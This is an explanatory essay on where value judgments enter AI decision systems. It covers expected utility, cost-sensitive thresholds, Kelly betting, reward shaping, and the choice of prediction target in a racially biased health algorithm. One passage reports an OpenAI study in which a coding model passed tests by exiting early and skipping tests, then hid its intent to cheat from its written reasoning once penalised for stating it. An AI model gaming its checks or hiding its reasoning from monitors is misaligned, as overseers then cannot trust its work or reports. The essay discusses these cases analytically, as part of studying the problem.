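# Separating prediction from preference: where value judgments enter AI decision systems

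## Beliefs, preferences and the rule that joins them

A decision system takes in information about a case and produces an action or a recommendation. Banks use such systems to approve or refuse card payments, hospitals to identify patients who need closer monitoring, and courts to advise judges on whom to release before trial. All of them rely on a prediction, which gives a probability for each possible outcome, and a preference, which ranks those outcomes from better to worse. Statisticians can learn predictions from records and score them against what happened. The records do not show how much each outcome mattered, so people have to supply the ranking.

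Decision theory, the study of rational choice shared by philosophy, economics and statistics, treats beliefs and preferences as separate inputs and supplies a rule for combining them. This lets a hospital buy a more accurate model without revising its views on which mistakes are worst, or revise those views without replacing the model. The separation may not hold in working systems, because values can also enter when people choose what to predict, how to train the model and when its output should trigger an action.

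### One decision, taken apart

*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) explains the scheme with the example of a cook making an omelet. The cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, still in its shell, that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The numbers in the table are illustrative and do not come from Savage.

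| Action | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelet (10) | no omelet, five good eggs wasted (0) |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash (9) | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash (7) |
| Throw away | five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted (7.5) | five-egg omelet (8) |

The columns are states, which describe the part of the world that the cook is unsure about. The rows are actions. Each cell holds an outcome, which describes what happens in every respect that someone cares about, so the table mentions the dirty saucer. Savage put no limit on what an outcome could include and listed money, health, the approval of friends and the will of God as examples. The numbers form a utility function, with higher numbers for outcomes the cook prefers.

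To choose, the cook multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability of the state that leads to it, adds up each row, and takes the action with the highest total. For an action *a* and states *s*:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × u(*a*, *s*)

If the chance of a rotten egg is 20%, the bowl has an expected utility (EU) of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.0, the saucer 8.6 and the bin 7.6, so the cook should use the saucer. Below 12.5% the bowl scores highest, and above 60% the bin does. A second cook agrees about the egg but hates washing up, and takes three points off for a dirty saucer instead of one. At 20% the saucer now scores 6.6, so this cook should use the bowl. The two cooks act differently even though they hold the same belief, and no further evidence about eggs would show either of them to be wrong.

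Jeffrey (1977), in *Savage's Omelet*, called the omelet the only example in Savage's book. It is a convenient example because nothing the cook does can turn the egg rotten. For a smoker deciding whether to quit, however, life expectancy both matters to the choice and depends on it. Savage's version of the theory requires redescribing the states so that they do not depend on the action, for instance as the ways the smoker's body might react to tobacco. Jeffrey's theory uses the probability of each result given the action, which is usually more natural for a system whose actions change what happens next.

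### What the theorems establish

Multiplying utilities by probabilities and adding the results needs a justification, because a cautious person might prefer to look only at the worst case. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic one in 1944. They set four conditions on a person's preferences over lotteries, which are options that yield various outcomes with stated probabilities. First, the person can compare any two lotteries. Second, the comparisons never run in a circle. Third, if one outcome ranks between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as the middle one. Fourth, a preference between two lotteries does not change when both are mixed with a third lottery in the same proportion. They proved that a person's preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher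 expected utility.

The third condition also gives a way to measure utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose this person is indifferent between a sure holiday in Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have 0.75. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have 4. Both scales represent the same preferences, because preferences determine utilities only once a zero point and a unit have been chosen, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit for temperature.

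The formula needs more than a ranking of outcomes. If four outcomes have the numbers 2, 4, 0 and 5, an even gamble on the first two averages 3 and an even gamble on the last two averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but raises the second gamble's average to 5, which makes it the better gamble. Because the zero and unit can be chosen freely, one person's numbers are also not comparable with another's. Two travellers may have identical preferences over the three cities even though one would be delighted with Cardiff and the other only dislikes it least. A system that serves many people therefore cannot add up their utility functions without a further assumption about how to compare them.

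Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Savage did not. His theorem starts from preferences over actions whose results depend on an uncertain state, and shows that if the preferences satisfy six axioms, they fit exactly one set of probabilities together with a utility function that is again free only in zero and unit. The idea behind it is simple. Someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails must think heads more likely. (Whether such numbers describe what is really in the person's head is a further question, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* leave open.)

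Two of Savage's axioms assume that beliefs are separate from values. One requires that an outcome be equally good whichever state it occurs in. Lemonade violates this requirement because it is better on a hot day. The remedy is to include the weather in the description of the outcome. The other axiom requires that the size of a prize not affect which event a person thinks is more likely. When people's attitudes violate these axioms, as in wishful thinking, Savage's theorem no longer separates the beliefs behind their choices from the values.

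Neither theorem determines which outcomes people ought to want. A cook who valued clean saucers above all food could satisfy every axiom. The axioms are requirements of consistency, and critics dispute them even on those terms. Many philosophers doubt that reason requires a person to be able to compare everything, such as two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. The condition about middling outcomes implies that a small enough chance of any outcome, even death, can be worth taking for a modest gain. This is less outrageous than it sounds, because people already take such a chance when they cross the road to pick up a $10 bill.

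The best-known objection to expected utility comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. In one version, 100 tickets go into a draw. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. The same people often prefer 33 tickets paying $2,500 to 34 tickets paying $2,400, with nothing on the rest. The second pair of options is the first pair with the $2,400 prize removed from the same 66 tickets in both options, so no utility function over sums of money fits both choices. One reply is that the outcomes need a fuller description, because ending up with nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 is worse than plain nothing. This makes the choices consistent with expected utility but creates a problem for Savage's theorem, which needs preferences over every possible pairing of states and outcomes. The more an outcome's description includes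 about the circumstances, the more of those pairings make no sense. For someone building a system, the safer lesson is that people may choose to adopt expected utility as a standard, but it predicts their actual choices poorly.

### Two actions and a threshold

Many systems face a simpler choice than the cook's. Suppose a hospital's software estimates the probability *p* that a patient will deteriorate overnight, and staff can either move the patient to a monitored bed or leave the patient on the ward. They can go wrong by moving someone who would have been fine, a false alarm, or by leaving someone who needed help, a missed case. Let c_FP be the cost of a false alarm, that is, the utility lost by acting when there was no need. Let c_FN be the cost of a missed case, the utility lost by holding back when there was. The expected loss from acting is (1 − *p*) × c_FP, and the expected loss from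 holding back is *p* × c_FN. Acting is at least as good when

(1 − *p*) × c_FP ≤ *p* × c_FN

and gathering the terms in *p* on one side gives

*p* ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The right-hand side is the threshold. Two hospitals running the same software can act differently on the same 20% risk. The first counts a missed case as nine times worse than a false alarm, so its threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, and it moves the patient. The second counts the two errors as equally bad, so its threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, and it does not move the patient. Over 100 such patients, moving everyone produces about 80 false alarms, while moving no one produces about 20 missed cases. The first hospital therefore compares 80 with 20 × 9 = 180 and moves them all, while the second compares 80 with 20 and moves none. Both hospitals decide correctly by their own values, using the same correct risk estimate.

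Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the same rule from a table with a cost for each combination of prediction and truth. Multiplying every entry by a positive constant or adding a constant to every entry changes no decision, so the unit and zero point are again arbitrary. Only the cost ratio matters, meaning how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. Both costs have to be positive, because otherwise the same action is best for every case and prediction is useless. Conversely, a threshold *t* implies a cost ratio of (1 − *t*)/*t*. Elkan noted that standard learning algorithms implicitly decide at a probability of 0.5, so a team that keeps this default has treated the two errors as equally bad, perhaps without discussing it.

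Costs can differ from case to case. In Elkan's example of a bank screening card payments, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, refusing a legitimate one costs $20 because it annoys the customer, approving a fraudulent one costs the full amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment once the probability of fraud reaches about 40%, but it should refuse a $1,000 payment at about 4%, even though the payment is then about 96% likely to be legitimate.

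Some mistakes in such tables are bookkeeping errors. Elkan's example is a widely used German credit dataset whose published table gives a bank's cost as 1 for refusing a good customer, 5 for lending to a bad one, and 0 otherwise. The two entries for refusal should match, because refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whoever applied. The error doesn't affect the threshold, which is still correct at a one-in-six chance of default, because the threshold depends only on the difference in cost between lending and refusing for each type of customer. But anyone who used the table to calculate how much money a lending system makes would get the wrong answer.

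### What better forecasts settle

The two hospitals disagree only about patients whose risk lies between 10% and 50%, and a better model can leave no patients in that range. Suppose the present model gives 100 patients a 20% risk each. If it is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, 20 of them will deteriorate. A sharper model, also calibrated, might split them into 75 patients at 4%, of whom 3 deteriorate, and 25 at 68%, of whom 17 do. Both hospitals would then move the 25 and leave the 75 where they are. With perfect forecasts, every patient would be at 0% or 100%. The threshold lies strictly between those two whenever both kinds of error count as harmful, so the hospitals would make the same decisions however they weighed one error against the other.

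Before that point, a more accurate model can make the cost ratio matter more. If a crude model puts 100 patients at 60%, both hospitals move all of them. If a better model puts 50 of those patients at 90% and the other 50 at 30%, the hospitals disagree about the second group.

Even a perfect forecast depends on someone's choice of what to forecast. If the software predicts every transfer to intensive care, somebody has already decided that a patient who dies on the ward without a transfer does not count as a missed case. The argument also covers only two outcomes, one of which everybody agrees is worse. Suppose a surgeon knew for certain that an operation would give a patient six more years in constant pain, and that drugs would give four years without it. The choice would still be hard, because the outcomes differ in both length of life and pain, and no forecast ranks them. Similarly, a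 hospital that knows exactly which thirty patients will deteriorate but has only twenty monitored beds must still decide who gets them.

### Working out the payoffs

Someone had to choose the $20 that Elkan assigns to an annoyed customer. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) built an economic theory of that task in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*. They divided a decision into prediction, which supplies information about the state, and judgment, which they defined as working out the payoff of each action in each state. Judgment in this sense takes time and effort, and they assumed that only people can do it. Textbook treatments, by contrast, take the utility function as known and examine how much a better forecast is worth.

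They too used card fraud as an illustration. A bank that knows whether a payment is honest needs only a ranking, in which approving an honest payment beats refusing it and refusing a fraudulent one beats approving it. If the bank is unsure, it also needs to know how much it loses by each mistake. In a second example, a machine reads a scan and reports a 66.6% chance that a mass in the liver is benign, a 33.3% chance that it is malignant and a 0.1% chance that it is not real. A doctor still has to establish how good or bad a biopsy would be in each case, and the same for doing nothing.

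Their model shows why the forecast may be worthless without that work. A decision maker can take a safe action with a known payoff or a risky one that pays well in some states and badly in others, but doesn't know at first which states are which. Suppose, with figures chosen for illustration, that the safe action pays 6 and the risky one pays 10 or 0. There are two equally likely states, and in each the risky action independently has an even chance of paying 10. With no help, the decision maker takes the safe action and gets 6, because the risky one averages only 5. A perfect forecast of the state changes nothing, because the risky action is still equally likely to pay 10 or 0 in that state. Knowing the payoffs without the forecast raises the average to 7, because a quarter of the time the risky action pays 10 in both states. With both the forecast and the payoffs, the average is 8.

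| | State unknown | State known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payoffs unknown | 6 | 6 |
| Payoffs known | 7 | 8 |

A forecast also saves effort, because people need to think through only the state that is going to arise. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that prediction and judgment are generally complements, so a fall in the price of prediction raises the value of working out what one wants. In their model, however, when judgment is so quick that people would have thought through both states anyway, further improvements in judgment lower the value of a forecast, making the two substitutes.

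In *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*, the economist Andrea Prat (2019) accepted the division and called the usual assumption of known payoffs "highly unrealistic", giving university admissions as an example. A university can train a model on past students and predict an applicant's grades fairly well. But in the long run it wants graduates who add to its reputation and finances, and nobody knows quite how grades relate to that. Prat also raised a difficulty for prediction, which is that past data cannot show how people will react to a system that does not exist yet. Applicants and fraudsters study the system and change their behaviour in response, so the training data no longer describe the people the model is used on.

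The weakest part of the theory is the assumption that only humans can exercise judgment. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb had already qualified it in an earlier paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). They observed that each time a person overrules a machine, the machine gains an example from which it can learn to predict the next override. They expected this learning to be limited where events are rare, where privacy makes data unavailable, and where workers do not want to train their own replacements. But a machine that learns this way is predicting people's judgments, including their errors, so the payoffs still come from the people it copies.

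Since then machines have taken on more of the work in between, such as scoring documents and ranking options. Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, proposes a finer division into four functions. Prediction concerns what is likely, and evaluation measures a case against a criterion. Judgment settles which grounds matter and what to conclude from them, and authorisation commits an organisation to act. Hill asks what would follow if machine evaluation became very cheap, and argues that the costs of the four functions need not fall together. Hill also warns that a large number of machine scores may contain little independent information. In one study Hill cites, nine language models acting as judges provided about as much information as two independent votes.

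Jev, the TypeSafe AI model named in Hill's title, returns decisions with probabilities for other software to use directly. TypeSafe suggests that customers set thresholds for when the software acts alone and when it passes a case to a person. If a firm lets the software act alone at 95% confidence or higher, and human reviewers are always right, then the firm has valued one wrong action at the cost of twenty reviews.

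## Stating preferences over outcomes, not over strategies

Whoever builds a decision system must first write down what it is for, but people often describe a strategy instead, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation. For example, a hospital manager might say that the software should move every patient with a risk above 10% to a monitored bed. This rule combines what the manager wants, presumably fewer deaths at an acceptable cost, with beliefs about how much monitoring helps.

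A wish belongs to the strategy if the person would drop it when the facts changed but their values did not. If monitored beds turned out to do nothing for patients, the manager would stop wanting to fill them, so that wish is part of the strategy. The manager would still want the patients to live, which makes that wish a preference.

Philosophers make the same distinction between instrumental values, which are things people want because of what they lead to, and terminal values, which are things people want for their own sake. Aristotle opened the *Nicomachean Ethics* with the example of bridle-making, which serves riding, which serves war. Some things have both kinds of value. Most people want good health because it lets them work and travel, but they would still want it if they did neither.

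The test counts some rules as part of the outcome rather than as strategies. Suppose nurses always ask patients before moving them. If they ask only because patients who object sleep badly, they would stop once they had an effective sleeping pill. But if they would still ask knowing that every patient would agree and sleep well, being asked matters in itself and belongs in the description of the outcome.

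The penalty assigned to an error can also depend on facts. A false alarm is harmful on a ward with two nurses because it takes one of them away from other patients. If the hospital hires more nurses, a false alarm does less harm, although nobody's values have changed.

### How much to stake on a good bet

Gambling is a simple test case because the outcome is a sum of money. Suppose someone can bet repeatedly, at even money, on an event that happens 60% of the time. What share of their wealth should they stake on each bet?

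If their utility is linear in money, so that every extra dollar counts the same, they should stake all of it. Staking a fraction *f* multiplies expected wealth by 1 + 0.2*f*, which is highest when *f* is 1. Staking everything each time also maximizes expected wealth over a series of bets. After ten bets, expected wealth is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times the starting amount. The bettor has a 0.6% chance of winning all ten and ending with 1,024 times the starting amount, and otherwise ends with nothing.

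Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, proposed choosing the stake that makes wealth grow fastest over a long run of bets. Each bet multiplies wealth, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the quantity to maximise is the expected logarithm:

G(*f*) = 0.6 log(1 + *f*) + 0.4 log(1 − *f*)

At the maximum, 0.6/(1 + *f*) equals 0.4/(1 − *f*), which gives *f* = 0.2. After ten bets, a bettor who stakes 20% each time has 1.48 times the starting wealth on average, and 1.22 times with the most likely result of six wins and four losses. Even ten straight wins give this bettor only 6.2 times the starting wealth, the same as the all-in bettor's average.

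Kelly showed that in an endless game, this bettor will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead. The reason, in Kelly's words, had "nothing to do with the value function" that the gambler attached to money. In one of the paper's examples, the gambler's wife allows bets of one dollar a week and forbids reinvesting the winnings. The gambler should then bet the whole dollar every week, because that is now the way to get ahead of everyone else. The aim is the same, but the best stake has gone from a fifth of the available money to all of it, so the 20% stake is a strategy by the test above.

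But choosing a strategy still requires some preference over outcomes. Kelly conceded that if the game stopped after a set number of bets, the right stake would depend on how the gambler valued being rich compared with being broke.

### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson argued this point for decades. Samuelson (2011), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*, a reprint of a 1971 paper, accepted that Kelly's rule makes it "virtually certain" that an investor will end a long sequence richer than with another rule, but this does not make the rule the best one for a finite number of bets, however large. For many ordinary utility functions, it is never even approximately best.

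Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, describes three investors whom Samuelson invented to make the argument. Tom's utility is the square root of wealth, Dick's is the logarithm and Harriet's is −1/*w*, where *w* is wealth. Ziemba added Victor, whose utility is linear. All of them would stake the same share of their wealth however rich they were, and Whelan (2023), in *Fortune's Formula or the Road to Ruin*, gives a formula for that share. For the 60% bet it reduces to

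*f* = (1 − *k*)/(1 + *k*), with *k* = (0.4/0.6)^(1/σ),

where σ measures aversion to risk and equals ½ for Tom, 1 for Dick and 2 for Harriet. Victor, who has no aversion to risk, stakes everything. The table applies this to ten bets.

| Investor | Utility | Stake | Expected wealth | Wealth after six wins, four losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Victor | *w* | 100% | 6.2 | 0 |
| Tom | √*w* | 38% | 2.1 | 1.01 |
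| Dick | log *w* | 20% | 1.48 | 1.22 |
| Harriet | −1/*w* | 10% | 1.22 | 1.16 |

All four agree that the chance of winning is 60%, but only Dick follows Kelly's rule.

Suppose Dick persuades Harriet to stake 20%. If her wealth starts at 1, a win raises it to 1.2 and raises her utility from −1 to −0.83, a gain of 0.17. A loss reduces her wealth to 0.8 and her utility to −1.25, a drop of 0.25. Her expected gain (0.6 × 0.17) and expected loss (0.4 × 0.25) are both 0.1, so the bet is worth exactly nothing to her. A hundred such bets are also worth nothing to her, although the typical result, with 60 wins, would make her more than seven times richer. A hundred bets at her own 10% stake are worth as much to her as multiplying her wealth by about 2.8 for certain. Following Dick's advice therefore harms her more the longer the game lasts.

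Samuelson made the point again in 1979 in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (Samuelson, 2011), a paper written in words of one syllable. He opened by admitting that the log bettor will probably "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk", but he didn't regard losing that contest as a mistake.

### The replies

Kelly's defenders have conceded most of this. Ziemba calls Samuelson's objections theoretically correct and illustrates one of them with a simulation of 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14 cents on the dollar. Out of 1,000 runs with Kelly stakes, 166 turned $1,000 into more than $100,000, but 130 made no profit, and the worst ended with $18. With half-size stakes, only one run passed $100,000, but only 46 failed to make a profit. *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* (2026) notes in a footnote that the Kelly rule is not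 optimal for every investor, even in the long run.

The more substantial defences of Kelly's rule assume a different preference. Harry Markowitz, a founder of modern portfolio theory whom Ziemba quotes, observed that the rule is optimal in the long run if investors' utility depends on their growth rate rather than their final wealth. The rule also suits someone who wants to reach a distant target as soon as possible, or who cares mainly about being richer than a rival. In *A resource theory of gambling*, Arcos, Renner and Oppenheim (2025) instead assume a gambler who wants the best chance of reaching a chosen rate of return after a fixed number of bets. The strategies they derive match those of people with different degrees of risk aversion, and Kelly's is one of them.

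These are claims about preferences, so an investor can reject them without making an error about gambling. Most investors should probably reject the one about growth rates. Someone saving for retirement wants an income in old age, and wants a high growth rate only because it helps provide that income. Samuelson called the growth criterion arbitrary.

In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011), the physicist Ole Peters tried to remove the choice of preference altogether. He argues that a person lives through one sequence of events, and should therefore look at the average growth rate over time instead of averaging over everything that might have happened. For bets that multiply wealth, this gives the same formula as logarithmic utility. But somebody still has to decide to average growth rates instead of dollars, and that decision introduces the logarithm.

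*Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem* (Doctor, Wakker and Wang, 2020) gives an example in which the growth rate ranks outcomes badly. A person with $10,000 faces three rounds of one of two processes. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round, which leaves less than a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by ten with probability 0.9999 and otherwise divides it by 10 to the power 200,000. More than 99.9% of the time, B leaves $10 million, but its rare loss is so extreme that A has the higher average growth rate. Virtually everyone would choose B. Since the growth rate here is an expected logarithm, the example is also evidence against logarithmic utility as a description of anyone's preferences over such extremes.

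Other arguments for Kelly's rule, common in online debates between gamblers and decision theorists, sound as though they concern only strategy but depend on preferences. One is that the rule is about repeated bets and has nothing to do with utility. Repetition and reinvestment do affect how much many people choose to stake, but they give Victor no reason to change, because staking everything maximises his expected wealth after any fixed number of bets. He has already taken into account that he will almost certainly go broke, and he accepts the risk for the sake of the rare run of wins. Telling him that he would probably be richer with Dick's utility function asks him to change his preferences and care about typical results instead of average ones.

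A subtler argument is that future opportunities change what money is worth now. Suppose someone needs exactly $40 for the last train home and has $20. With nothing to bet on, the $20 is useless. If a stranger offers a fair double-or-nothing bet, the $20 gives them a 50% chance of getting home. It has gained instrumental value from a fact about the world, while their preference for getting home has stayed the same. If a long series of future bets made the instrumental value of everyone's money roughly logarithmic, Kelly's rule would be a good strategy for almost any preference. But this fails for Tom, Harriet and Victor, because the stake that is best for each of them in a single bet remains best however many bets follow.

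Researchers can easily mistake a strategy for a preference. Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, asked people to choose between gambles. The players' choices fitted a roughly logarithmic utility function when the gambles multiplied their money, and a roughly linear one when the gambles added or subtracted fixed sums. If a person's utility function seems to change when only the arithmetic of the game changes, the fitted curve probably describes a strategy. Doctor and colleagues made this criticism of an earlier version of the study. They argued that because the players received only a final sum, an analysis of their preferences should have started from that sum instead of treating each round as the only one. They added that multiplying gambles are harder to assess, which may have made people more cautious.

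### When a method becomes the goal

A system whose goal is a strategy will keep following it after the facts change. Suppose a betting program's goal is "stake 20%". If the chance of winning falls from 60% to 50%, each pair of one win and one loss multiplies its wealth by 1.2 × 0.8, or 0.96, and after 50 such pairs it has 13% of its money left. If the chance rises to 90%, the program still stakes 20%, although Dick would want to stake 80%. A program that stored Dick's utility function and his prediction separately would adjust its stake in both cases.

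Milestones cause a different problem in reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns the strategy that earns the highest total. In the late 1990s, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to ride to a destination and rewarded it for progress along the way. They did not penalize it for moving away from the destination, so it learned to ride in circles near the start, collecting the reward for progress on every lap.

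*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a 2025 OpenAI paper by Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues, describes a modern case. A language model was trained to write code and rewarded for passing automated tests. The developers wanted working code, and passing tests is a sign of it. The model found that it could end the program early with an exit code that signalled success, before all the tests had run, and that it could raise an error that caused tests to be skipped. Both tricks earned the reward without solving the task. The researchers then penalised the model whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model continued to cheat but stopped writing the intention down. The researchers wanted a model that did not cheat, but they had again trained it on a sign of what they wanted, in this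 case reasoning that showed no intention to cheat.

### Hints that leave the best strategy unchanged

Developers still have good reasons to reward intermediate steps. A system that receives a reward only at the end of a long task may wander for a very long time before it earns anything. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found in 1999 how to give such hints safely. The developer assigns each situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which is a guess at how promising that situation is. When the system moves from *s* to *s*′, it receives an extra reward of

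F = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the discount factor, the weight that a reward keeps for each step of delay.

A robot moves along a corridor with three positions: the start, a door and a desk. Reaching the desk earns 10 points and ends the task. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, walking straight there takes two steps and is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 points. If the developer adds 3 points for every arrival at the door, going straight to the desk is worth 3 + 9 = 12 points, but walking back and forth between the start and the door forever is worth 3/(1 − 0.81), or about 15.8. The highest-scoring strategy is therefore never to reach the desk.

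Now suppose the developer gives the door a potential of 3 and the other two positions a potential of 0. Walking from the start to the door adds 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points, and leaving the door in either direction subtracts 3. The round trip from the start to the door and back adds 2.7 − 0.9 × 3 = 0 points.

| Reward | Straight to the desk | Back and forth forever |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Desk only | 9 | 0 |
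| 3 points for each arrival at the door | 12 | 15.8 |
| Potential-based hint | 9 | 0 |

The general proof works the same way. Along any path, the potential the robot gains on entering each situation cancels the potential it loses on leaving. This leaves only −Φ of the starting situation, as long as the potentials are bounded and the end of the task has a potential of zero. Every strategy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, so the strategies stay in the same order. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any hint without this form changes which strategy is best for some environment and original reward.

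An accurate potential can make learning much easier. If the developer sets each position's potential to the most reward the robot can still earn from there, which is 9 at the start and 10 at the door, every step along the direct route has a combined reward of 0. Turning back at the door has a combined reward of 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9. The robot can then find the best move by looking one step ahead. An inaccurate potential may slow learning by leading the robot to explore in the wrong direction, but it doesn't change which strategy is best.

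Potential-based shaping guarantees only that the added hint does not change how strategies rank under the original reward. It does not correct mistakes in that reward. If OpenAI had added such a hint to its reward for passing tests, ending the program early would have ranked just as high.

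## Choosing what the model should predict

A model that only predicts can also end up predicting a proxy for what its developers want. They have to choose a target, the recorded variable that the model learns to predict, and few databases directly measure what people care about. A hospital's records contain bills, diagnoses and test results, but no entry for how much a patient needs help.

### An algorithm that predicted cost

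*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) reported an audit of software that US health systems used to find patients for extra care. The care programmes gave people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places were expensive, so hospitals wanted to offer them to the patients who needed them most. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million people a year.

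The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims to predict their total medical costs for the next year. It did not use race. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Outsiders can rarely examine a commercial algorithm, but this team had its inputs, its scores and the patients' later records. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. Among patients with the same score, they compared the number of active chronic illnesses in the following year and measurements such as blood pressure and blood sugar. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

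The algorithm's forecasts of cost were roughly calibrated for both Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and a perfect forecast of cost would have reproduced this gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap, including poor transport, the demands of work and child care, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors.

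The researchers estimated the effect of a correction in two ways. In a simulation, they replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No working model could be expected to match this result, because the swaps used illnesses recorded after the algorithm had scored the patients. The researchers also trained three new models that differed only in their target. The table describes the top 3% of patients each model chose.

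| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicted the other two models' targets reasonably well, so a general accuracy check would not have shown how much the choice of target affected who got help. Doctors' discretion raised the share of Black patients among those enrolled only slightly, to 19.2% from the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

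Part of the problem was a factual mistake, since cost did not track illness equally well in both groups. After correcting it, a hospital still has to choose what to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues call predicting cost reasonable, because one aim of the programmes was to save money. A hospital with that aim might do better to predict avoidable costs, while one that wants to help the sickest patients would predict illness. Counting illnesses involves a further judgment, because it gives an underactive thyroid the same weight as heart failure. Cost is the right target for other decisions. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) lists pricing and setting aside reserves among the proper uses of spending forecasts, but warns against relying on them alone to decide who would benefit from more care.

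### What happened afterwards

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. It worked with the researchers to try a new target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. In October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth Group to show that the algorithm, called Impact Pro, did not discriminate, or to stop using it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*.

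Members of the same team later worked with dozens of organisations, and *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) reports that a wrong target was a far more common cause of bias than poor prediction of the right one. For example, clinics want to know which patients will choose to skip an appointment, but their software learns from all missed appointments, including those of patients who had no way of getting there. No automatic check finds this error, because the model may predict its recorded target very well. To find it, someone must first describe the ideal target, which in the *Playbook*'s words "embodies our value system".

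Later research offers some help with imperfect targets. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method for choosing the least biased target from a list that people must still draw up, and tests it on the same three targets with data from only 1,024 patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) shows that adding information to a model can make the problem worse. If police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, a model that uses data on where people live may predict arrests better but crimes worse.

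An audit must also measure need, and its result can depend on which measure the auditor picks. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical AI before use, therefore requires a measure that is not derived from the model's own target. Under the framework, if two measures give different results, the hospital should look for a better measure before drawing a conclusion.

The federal health technology office found that 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2024 (ASTP, 2025). Of those, 82% checked it for accuracy and 74% for bias, according to Healthcare Dive, although fewer did so for all or most of their models. The cost algorithm would have passed an accuracy check against its own target.

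A 2024 federal rule forbids discrimination through tools that support decisions about patient care. It covers even paper flowcharts for triage, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions*. A court struck down other parts of the rule in October 2025, but the rest remains in force, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026). The rule also requires hospitals to look for tools whose inputs measure race or another protected trait. That search would have missed the cost algorithm because race was not one of its inputs, although the general ban would still have applied.

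A rule finalised in late 2023 required developers of certified health software to disclose 31 items about how each AI tool was built, tested and maintained (The Regulatory Review, *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, 2026). The government dropped this "model card" requirement in October 2026 (Pennic, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, 2026). Without it, hospitals may find it hard to learn what a tool predicts. In a worked example in the *Playbook*, the head of a health team knows only that the software predicts "risk", and an auditor has to read the developer's promotional material to discover that it predicts cost.

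### The outcome under each action

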